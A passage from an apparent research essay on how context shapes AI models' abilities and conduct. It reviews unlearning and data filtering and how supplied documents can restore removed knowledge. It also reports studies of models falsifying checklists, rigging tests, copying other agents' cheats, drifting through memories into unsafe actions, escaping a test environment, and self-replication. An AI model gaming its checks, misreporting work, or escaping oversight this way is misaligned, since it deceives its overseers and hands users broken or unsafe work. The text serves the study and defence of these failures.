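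A few months later, an automatic method did do better. *Skill∞* (2026) starts with a generic skill file and optimizes it for the task. On SkillsBench, agents passed 60.7% of tasks with the optimized files, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. No specialist had to supply the procedures, so the lack of expert instructions was only a temporary obstacle, at least for these tasks. But these tasks have automatic tests that give a clear pass or fail, and the method may not work as well where nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

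Results for individual tasks are much less reliable than the averages. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, audited the benchmark's code and 7,554 of its public runs. Four tasks had only placeholder skill folders, and one harness added 48 built-in skills in most runs. Skill files had seemed to make agents worse on some tasks, but none of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

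Safety testers often care about one particular task. If a tester gives the model a document, runs the task three times and sees no improvement, that is only weak evidence that the document doesn't help. For a model that succeeds half the time, three runs each with and without the document give a standard error of about 41 percentage points for the difference in success rates. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 50 runs in each condition.

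### Putting removed knowledge back

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by leaving that subject out of the training data, or they can try "unlearning", which changes a trained model's weights to remove the knowledge. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither method can guarantee that the model won't use the knowledge, because a user can supply it in the prompt.

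In their example, a model has learned the concepts of ears, eyes, tails, size, stripes and galloping. It has also learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, leaving the model exactly as if it had never read about one. A user can still write that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", and the model would lose the concept of a zebra too.

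At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, so if the argument against unlearning applies to that model, it applies to every real method. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They admit that filters probably have limits too, partly because the right response to a request can depend on its context.

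The paper contains no experiments, and its example is easy because one sentence is enough to define a tiger for somebody who knows cats. Much dangerous expertise consists of long procedures and practical judgement, which nobody can restore in a sentence. The argument proves that removing knowledge can't be a complete defense, but it doesn't show how much material a user would need to restore it.

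### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full dataset and others on versions with documents related to dangerous biology removed.

The stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list. This cut 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A less strict version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and kept many of them, reducing the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

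To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they used subsets of questions that were harder to guess. In the harder of two formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not fall noticeably.

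The missing knowledge was also hard to restore with further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and the models still resisted learning it. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Then the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model write a question about each one. An expert would know the answers, while a layperson would find the questions hard without the abstracts and trivial with them. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, even though 10,000 steps of training had not removed their ignorance.

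A second defense, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. It did stop the models from using the abstracts, but fine-tuning a model on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. No combination of defenses worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. Circuit breaking is therefore more useful for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers than for one whose weights they can download.

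The experiment with abstracts is less alarming than it may seem because the researchers chose questions that a layperson could answer by reading the abstract. Anyone who had the abstract hardly needed the model. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use directly. The questions don't test the dangerous case, in which a model can put a document into practice but a layperson can't. The models were also small and had no training as assistants or agents, so a frontier model could probably do far more with the same abstract.

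### Does removal work better in larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, because useful documents often contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

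At the largest size, a model trained on the full data needed only about 1/7,000 as much computing to predict medical text as well as the filtered model did. To match a model trained with whole-document filtering, it needed about 1/30 as much. The effect grew with model size. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

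*DETER* (2026) filters out medical text and also trains a model against it. In a model with 113 million weights, this combination gave a much better trade-off between resisting later medical training and keeping general performance than training against the text alone. Doing this for a real hazard requires someone to identify the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes getting good labels at that scale as the critical difficulty.

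These results measure what a model knows without help. They are good evidence that ignorance deepens as filtered models grow, but larger models also tend to be better at learning from documents, and neither study tested how well its filtered models could use a medical textbook. In one version of Rathi and Radford's design, the model could read the medical words but didn't learn to predict them. In another, it saw a blank in place of each one. Rathi and Radford note that a model that reads the words might still learn to represent them in context, so the second version may leave a model less able to follow a medical document. Giving both models the same textbook chapter could test this.

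### When unlearning damages more than memory

Unlearning can have the opposite effect, making a model less able to use context. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing information from a model's weights from suppressing it in the model's output, and in practice many methods do some suppression. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that suppression can also affect the same information when it appears in the prompt.

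Researchers trained two small models on invented authors, used six methods to make the models forget some of those authors, and then asked about the forgotten authors with the answers in the prompt. On Google's Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. In one case, the prompt contained the right answer, but the model produced a string of repeated syllables.

This is evidence that these unlearning methods do something cruder than removing knowledge. It is not evidence against Shumailov and colleagues, whose argument assumes that a model can use whatever a user supplies. The damage also doesn't have to be permanent. When Peng and colleagues added a term to the unlearning process that rewarded correct use of supplied facts, average scores on Gemma-2B-IT rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1, while the models still couldn't recall the facts unaided.

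Peng and colleagues wanted that result because they were concerned with copyrighted books and personal records, which a user may be entitled to supply. A developer worried about weapons would want to keep the suppression. The same method can't serve both purposes without a way to distinguish the two kinds of material.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The largest published case of removing training material comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its models. In October 2026 it removed material related to cyberattacks from some of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

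Removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. This may have hidden part of the effect, because retrying can make up for weaker skills. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 54% before removal and 43% after. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough guide.

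The 81% can't show that the model learned from its context what Moonshot had removed, because both versions took the same test with the same help, including the program's source code and a short hint. There are simpler explanations for the high score. Moonshot removed the material from two later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned earlier. Attacking software also takes much the same knowledge as debugging it, and Maier reports that the hacking ability had grown out of broad training on code, which Moonshot kept.

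Moonshot would have to run both versions with and without relevant documents to measure what context contributes. If the documents narrowed the 9.5-point gap, they would be replacing some of what the filter removed, but if both versions improved equally, the documents would be useful without making up for the filter.

### How much removal still costs an attacker

The best reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that a safeguard can be worth having even if attackers can get around it. An attacker using a model that lacks certain knowledge has to work out what is missing, find it, supply it in a usable form, and get the model to apply it correctly. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good material for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. (The fairly harmless test and data they used cost more than $200,000 to make.) Models also often fail at the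 last step. The best score on CL-bench in May was 27.9%, even with all the necessary material in the context.

A 28% success rate is less reassuring when the model can retry. If attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time. But an attacker benefits only if they can recognize the successful attempt. That is easy when breaking into a computer, because the attack either works or doesn't. In much of biology and chemistry, a novice couldn't tell a correct procedure from plausible wrong ones, and testing them would be slow, expensive and dangerous for the novice.

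Finding the material is also getting easier, because an agent with a search tool can look for documents itself. Constantin reports that in August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Searching still cannot find material that is secret or that experts have never written down.

Removing specialized knowledge seems well worth doing when that knowledge is scarce in public and hard to check, especially as protection against people with little expertise. Removal protects much less against hacking, because hacking relies on the same skills as ordinary programming and every attempt gives clear feedback. It doesn't justify claiming that a model is incapable of something in either case.

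Learning from context can also help defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of a model's weights and let only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. A vaccine laboratory could then use the model for work that requires this knowledge, while anonymous users could not. This works only if access to the database is controlled and the model stays on the company's servers.

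### Testing for abilities that arrive later

A useful test has to include the tools, memory and documents that a capable user would have. For an agent with a memory, that means testing it after weeks of work as well as on its first day. Limits on time or steps also need care, because an attacker may not face them. The 12-turn limit in *FinSkillBench* was reasonable for comparing agents, but an attacker can take 1,200 turns.

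Testers can't try every document that might be put in a model's context, but they can give the model the best instructions an expert could write. If the model still fails over many runs, it is unlikely to succeed with worse instructions. Expert instructions for a dangerous task would themselves be dangerous, so few people should have them. For most research, a harmless substitute subject such as medicine is a better choice.

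Even a good test of a model's abilities goes out of date as people find ways to improve the model after its original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements to finished models from tools, better prompts, scaffolding (an older word for much of what a harness does), selection among several answers, and extra training data. They compared these by estimating how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

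Some of these methods changed the model's weights through fine-tuning, but this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues warned that such improvements might be hard to govern because so many people could make them. The two million skill files in public collections suggest that they were right.

The leading developers' safety frameworks have dealt with such gains mainly through rules on when to test again. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the thresholds at a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Testers also had to consider the scaffolding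 and expert prompts that a realistic attacker would have, and to forecast how much scores might rise before the next round. In 2026 Anthropic moved to regular risk reports. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 calls for a new assessment when the old one no longer applies because of a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model, such as a major new feature.

These rules cover a developer's own changes better than changes made by others. OpenAI's framework applies if OpenAI gives a model a new kind of memory, but when a customer builds one or a stranger publishes an excellent skill file, the developer's plans haven't changed and it may not even know. Testing on a fixed schedule is a better safeguard against these outside changes, provided that testers use the best public harnesses and skill files available at the time instead of reusing those from the last test.

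A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model if it finds a new ability. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for later gains in ability before releasing it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would mean judging the release by how far its 81% might rise with a year of better tools.

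## Bad conduct picked up from context

Context can change a model's conduct without changing its abilities. For example, a model that is able to rig a test may never do so until it reads that another agent rigged one and got credit for it.

Context can change a model's conduct in several ways. The model imitates examples, because it was pretrained to continue patterns. It infers what role it is playing, as Claude may have done in Anthropic's fictional blackmail tests. It also tends to repeat actions that got a good score or a grateful reply earlier in the context.

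The Bayesian account can treat roles the same way as rules. Suppose training left a model with a 99% weight on the role of a careful adviser and 1% on a reckless one, and the reckless adviser is three times as likely to give each reckless answer in the prompt. Two such answers raise the weight on the reckless role to 8%, four raise it to 45%, and eight raise it to 98.5%. If models work anything like this, eight bad answers about money could change the advice on every other subject, because a person who is reckless about money is often reckless in general.

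### Narrow examples, broad misconduct

Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They attributed it to a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow its context.

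In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which feature of the prompt leads a model to pick up bad conduct. They placed eight harmful answers, about either risky investments or extreme sports, before 64 other questions. In one version, the answers appeared as an assistant's replies to earlier questions, with a space for the next reply. In the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from documents to consult.

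Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers more often when the text appeared as examples, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of answers that the researchers tried, and also on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model that had seen the examples recommended cutting off the user's social support to force a "sink-or-swim" adaptation. The model that had seen the documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

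An explicit request to continue in the same style had a larger effect. It raised the misaligned share from 3.9% to 52.3% when the harmful answers appeared as a log of an assistant's replies, and from 0% to 68.0% when they appeared as documents. The same request did no harm when the answers were safe. A model asked to continue a reckless style is partly just obeying, so these increases are less worrying than the 30-point gap, which appeared without any such request.

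The gap was smaller in Grok 4.1, and Liu and colleagues found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, the finance gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as the model refused more often, a pattern the simple calculation above would not predict. Other work has found that many examples can weaken trained refusals, so adding examples can evidently improve or worsen conduct.

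Bad examples in a prompt may not change a model in the same way as bad examples in fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that their fine-tuned models misbehaved most on questions that resembled the training data and less on questions that differed more from it. They found no such pattern when they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona. A persona prompt isn't a set of examples, so this doesn't settle the matter, but a fix for misalignment from one source may not work on misalignment from the other.

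### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. It is an old problem in training, but in 2024 Pan and colleagues showed that it can also happen during use, when a model acts, sees the result and adjusts its next attempt.

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave OpenAI models a checklist of uncompleted research tasks. The models could get a high reward only by editing the checklist so that it looked finished. After a low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve, and tried again with the earlier attempts still in its context. GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2% of these runs, though it had never done so in 10,000 single attempts. For other models, the share of runs with a falsified checklist rose from close to zero on the first attempt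 to as much as 97%.

Reflection on the reward must have contributed to the 2%. With no cases in 10,000 attempts, the chance per attempt is very probably below 0.03%, so a model given ten independent attempts would falsify the checklist less than 0.3% of the time. But in this set-up honest models had no way to score well and were repeatedly asked to do better, conditions that few employers create on purpose. In the most serious task, where the model could have rewritten the code that calculated its reward, reflection alone never led it to do so.

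Newer experiments use feedback that is wrong by accident, which is common in real programming. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. Models could revise their programs over several turns and saw one failed test each time. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse as they revised, and they sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy a false test. Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse with further turns, although it improved steadily when the tests were right.

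Crude cheating, such as writing the expected output into the program, was fairly rare in most of these models. More often, a model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. This looks more like misplaced trust than dishonesty, though the user gets a broken program in both cases.

Reward hacking increased when Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to revise programs, from 229 cases before the training to 855 afterwards. When they added examples with false test results to the training, the count fell to 85. The model then did slightly worse on an outside test, apparently because it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback.

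A longer project gives an agent more rounds of feedback to exploit. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as they worked, and a hidden set checked whether the same features worked together. Nearly every agent passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones by a wide margin, and extra rounds of revision didn't reliably narrow the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

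Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that writes a lookup table is cheating, but one whose features work separately and fail when combined may just have written buggy software. Their results do show that more feedback from the same tests won't fix either problem.

When feedback comes from another model, a system can exploit it without breaking any rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt-writer whose output was scored by an AI judge. The judge gave higher scores to answers containing certain technical terms, so the prompt-writer added a standard preamble full of them to every answer. The scores rose, though the preamble added nothing of substance.

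### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams read one another's work, so one agent can copy another's shortcut. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a single working session of one of six commercial models.

Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic label marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

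The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only model in the first 14 experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem alone, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
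| An accepted cheat, and a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The figures seem to come from teams whose records filled up with their own work, and a team with no cheats may have had a problem that was harder to cheat on. In a later experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the record beforehand, so that only the record differed. The effects were still very large. One cheat raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%, GPT-4.1's from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

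Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, the share of cheats was 30% where the honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings. The networks used two problems, though, and on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating evidently depends on the task as well as on the neighbors.

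Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat. Other Claude models have copied cheating from context. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to rig their tests, then showed their code to other models as reference material for new tasks. With ten reference programs, Claude Opus 4.7 rigged its own tests 85% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 17% of the time, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Many weaker models also had rates close to zero, but Hu and colleagues point out that some of them may have been unable to copy the trick.

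In both studies, researchers planted most of the initial cheats. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It describes an incident in which agents picked up exploits from one another through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged their bad conduct more than caused it.

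### Memories that wear down safe behavior

An agent that keeps a memory can pick up bad conduct from its own past work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that had helped. They then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the saved strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

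No user had tried to corrupt this agent, and its lessons were about fixing bugs. But the comparison was with an empty memory, so some of the decline may come from having a lot of technical text in the prompt, whatever its content.

In another test, a simulated customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it was behaving far less safely, and its records showed that it had come to associate refunds with high ratings. Each check used only ten test requests, but the mechanism is plausible. Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand in which the most successful past action was wrong for the new customer. In one, a medical agent whose soothing replies had earned good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely in these cases without the memories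 of past interactions.

Memories of reasonable requests can also cause harm. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up. The agent saves this as a preference and later acts without checking when the stakes are high. A remembered request for kindness similarly led agents to endorse incorrect work. On the faulty-test problems Vaid used, stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models cheated more once they had memory, so Opus 5.5's clean record may not hold for an agent with months of notes.

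Drift in an agent's conduct is easy to mismeasure. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gives the example of an email agent whose violations change from week to week because the emails change. A company that plots violations against time could attribute a rise to the agent's memory when the emails caused it, or miss a real decline in conduct during a week when the emails prompted few violations. Testing the agent with its memory and a copy without it on the same fixed set of requests avoids this problem.

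### Learning or selection

Did these models learn to misbehave from their context, or did the context select conduct that training had already put there?

Much of the evidence favors selection. Eight answers about investments contain no information about how to give bad advice on loneliness. Luna cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, with no example to copy. Changing only the label on a cheat also changed how many agents copied it. Vaid explains that acceptance works as permission, and measurements inside a small open model partly support this. On a scale from 0 (the internal state of a model working alone) to 1 (that of a model told that cheating was allowed), an accepted cheat produced 0.49 and the same cheat without labels produced 0.35.

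The eight harmful answers that changed Gemini's conduct had no effect on GPT-5.5, which suggests that much of a model's susceptibility to such examples comes from its weights.

But selection can't be the whole explanation. Working code for a cheat raised cheating among single agents from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, even when nothing indicated who had written the code, so some agents had lacked a method. The service agent had to learn during deployment that refunds earned high ratings from its particular customers, although its tendency to act on whatever earns a high rating presumably came from training. If training rewarded good service and good ratings together, this is close to goal misgeneralization.

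Models seem to pick up from context mostly information about what is possible, normal and rewarded, and training largely determines what they do with it. This distinction is partly one of degree, since the Bayesian account describes even learning rules as choosing among candidates.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If an agent learned a trick from the shared record, deleting the trick should solve the problem. But if the record only brought out a disposition the agent already had, many other texts could bring it out again after the deletion. The developer then has to change the weights, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained a model on false test results. The drawback is that a model that learns to distrust feedback will sometimes ignore good feedback.

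A developer can't tell from the misconduct alone which case it is dealing with. To find out, it can remove the example but leave the label or the statement about acceptance, then do the reverse, and see which change restores good conduct. In Vaid's version of this test, removing the labels cut copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, and removing the statement cut it to 68. Most agents still copied the cheat, so removing one source of permission at a time is not a dependable fix.

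### Correcting conduct through context

Context can also improve conduct. Liu and colleagues added a system message saying that the harmful answers were untrusted evidence. Models normally treat system messages as having more authority than the user's text. In each of four tests, misaligned answers fell from between 40% and 56% to none out of 105. The researchers did not test the message against an attacker who kept adapting, but it is an easy precaution against accidents.

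Warnings from other agents also help if they come early. In one of Vaid's experiments, with one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat. It therefore makes sense to run hidden tests before marking anything as accepted, so that cheats don't get that label.

Shao and colleagues tried telling agents with memories that the memories were for reference only and that the agents had to make their own decisions. The coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original 99.4%. An agent can also store good examples. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that saved records of refusals made an agent safer but also made it fail more often on harmless tasks. It apparently generalized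 from its refusals as broadly as other agents generalize from their own cheating.

A bad influence, like an outdated fact, is also easier to remove from context than from weights. After a cheat was accepted, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the bad influence had disappeared with the conversation. Shao and colleagues tried to repair a model whose self-training had made it less safe, but extra safety training raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

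Someone has to recognize a harmful entry before deleting it, and "the user prefers not to be asked for confirmation" looks innocent. A better note would record that the user, on a particular day, asked not to be asked for confirmation when clearing temporary files. An agent that reads this before deleting a customer database has a reason to ask first, and a person who reviews the notes can see whether the agent has exceeded the permission.

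Removing a bad lesson quickly also matters, because other agents may copy it into their own notes, and a developer may later train on the logs. Nobody yet knows whether an accepted cheat does lasting damage once it enters a training set, but deleting the original note at that point would not undo any damage.

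## What this implies for forecasts of autonomous adaptation

To adapt autonomously, an AI system has to overcome unforeseen obstacles over weeks or months with no human help. No one reviews its notes to delete a bad lesson or helps when it gets stuck. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI systems will be able to adapt this way, and much of the disagreement is about whether in-context learning is enough.

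The idea entered safety testing in 2023 through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then called ARC Evals. Its report that year, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the combined abilities to acquire resources, make copies of oneself, and adapt to new challenges outside the laboratory. METR built four simple agents and tested them on 12 related tasks, of which they completed only the easiest. METR still warned that its tests could not rule out such abilities in the next generation of models, and that fine-tuning existing models could produce much more competent agents.

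Tests since then have mostly covered parts of this combination. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that systems built on language models have already copied themselves without human help. It also notes that Anthropic's version of the concept gives more attention to hacking and deceiving people.

For an AI agent, copying itself is probably easier than keeping the copies running for months. To copy itself, the agent follows a known procedure and can check whether the copy runs. To keep the copies running, it has to deal with whatever goes wrong, without a written procedure to follow.

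### Patel on learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the best-known argument that current systems lack something essential. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called continual learning a huge bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.) He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his podcast and found it hard to get humanlike labor out of the models. He argued that large companies were slow to adopt AI for the same reason, not because their managers were timid.

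In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel predicted that some company would probably release something in 2026 and call it continual learning, but that the human-level version might take another five to ten years. He expected progress to be gradual, so the first company to make headway would not gain a runaway lead. He also argued that training models in advance to use web browsers and spreadsheets is a waste of money if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

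A third possibility is that training on many checkable tasks makes a model able to learn on the job. Patel seems to have moved close to this view in 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Patel now says such training produces an agent competent enough to start getting real experience. By the end of 2027, such an agent might work alongside a person for a week, and a thumbs-up at the end would trigger an update of its weights. Experience from use would then replace training before release as the main source of improvement.

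One candidate for the update is on-policy self-distillation. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's next-word predictions when it sees only the task move closer to its predictions when it also has the whole week's work in context. The fresh model then acts as though it remembered the week. This method doesn't need an outside score at every step, but the week's lessons must be right. If the agent confused cents with dollars and a user gave a thumbs-up without noticing, the update would train that confusion into the weights.

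Patel wants lessons stored in the weights partly because context uses so much memory. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate calculations for each token in its context. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text, roughly 35 million times less. A model can therefore learn very thoroughly from a little text in context, but learning from a lot of text this way takes a lot of memory. Learning in the weights is better suited to a lot of text than to a little. Patel's example is a code-completion model that does learn from its users, but it gets over 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them.

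### The case that context is enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* dates the public disagreement to August 2025 and reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, later took Patel's side. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said in a February 2026 interview that AGI was just a few years away, and discussed why training on specific tasks might lead to general ability. He has also suggested that models may not need to change their weights to learn a job, because a long enough context could serve the same purpose.

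Patel states the argument fairly. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so a model that could fit six months of experience into its context could complete its training period there. At 30,000 tokens a day, a million-token context fills up in 33 working days, and six months come to about 3.75 million tokens, less than four times as much. At Llama 3 70B's storage per token, that would take 1.2 terabytes of fast memory for each job the model was learning. Newer designs need less, but an hour of video takes around a million tokens, so this estimate applies only to jobs that consist mostly of text.

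Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. It adds that very long contexts will be slow and expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms. The maximum length doesn't seem to have kept growing 30-fold a year. Google offered a million tokens in 2024, and Anthropic's flagship models still have that limit.

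Amodei told Patel that a model's performance may fall if it has to handle longer contexts in use than in training. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The remark also fits Amodei's position, because if short training contexts cause the drop, the remedy is to train on longer ones, which costs money but requires no new idea.

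A more modest version of the case relies on notes. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are already getting better at ignoring irrelevant memories and finding details in long contexts, and that ordinary progress on both should make this kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Notes also carry over when a company replaces an agent's weights, because the new model can read what the old one wrote.

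Patel doubts that notes can teach a skill, and compares learning from them to learning the saxophone from a page on which the previous beginner wrote down what went wrong. The comparison works well for skills that people can't put into words, but much less well for facts that are easy to write down, such as where the electronics reviews are.

### Chollet, Hassabis and new methods

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew. ARC Prize says an intelligent system, by this definition, can adapt to problems its developers did not anticipate. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports Chollet's view in 2025 that making models larger had, alone, reached its limits, partly because it had made memorized skill harder to distinguish from general intelligence.

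Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has also named continual learning among the missing pieces, and he puts particular weight on invention. One test he has proposed is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could arrive at general relativity. Someone can think such abilities are missing and still forecast rapid progress, as Hassabis did in 2025 when he expected an automated AI researcher within a few years.

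If Amodei is right, an agent whose weights stay fixed should keep improving for months as its context grows. Patel would expect the agent to pick up a job's basic facts and then level off. Chollet's view implies that existing models will at first fail each really new kind of test, and that scores will rise once companies train models for that kind of test.

Models that had done well on the earlier puzzles scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, which fits Chollet's prediction. But new models reached 100% within nine months, which counts against it. ARC Prize plans to repeat the experiment with a successor, ARC-AGI-4.

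### Inventing a training method

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI directly tested whether AI models can invent. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new technique for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Their results were compared with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

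On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, the figure fell to 15%. The idea behind the method seems to have come from earlier work that Sol had learned about. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to its write-up.

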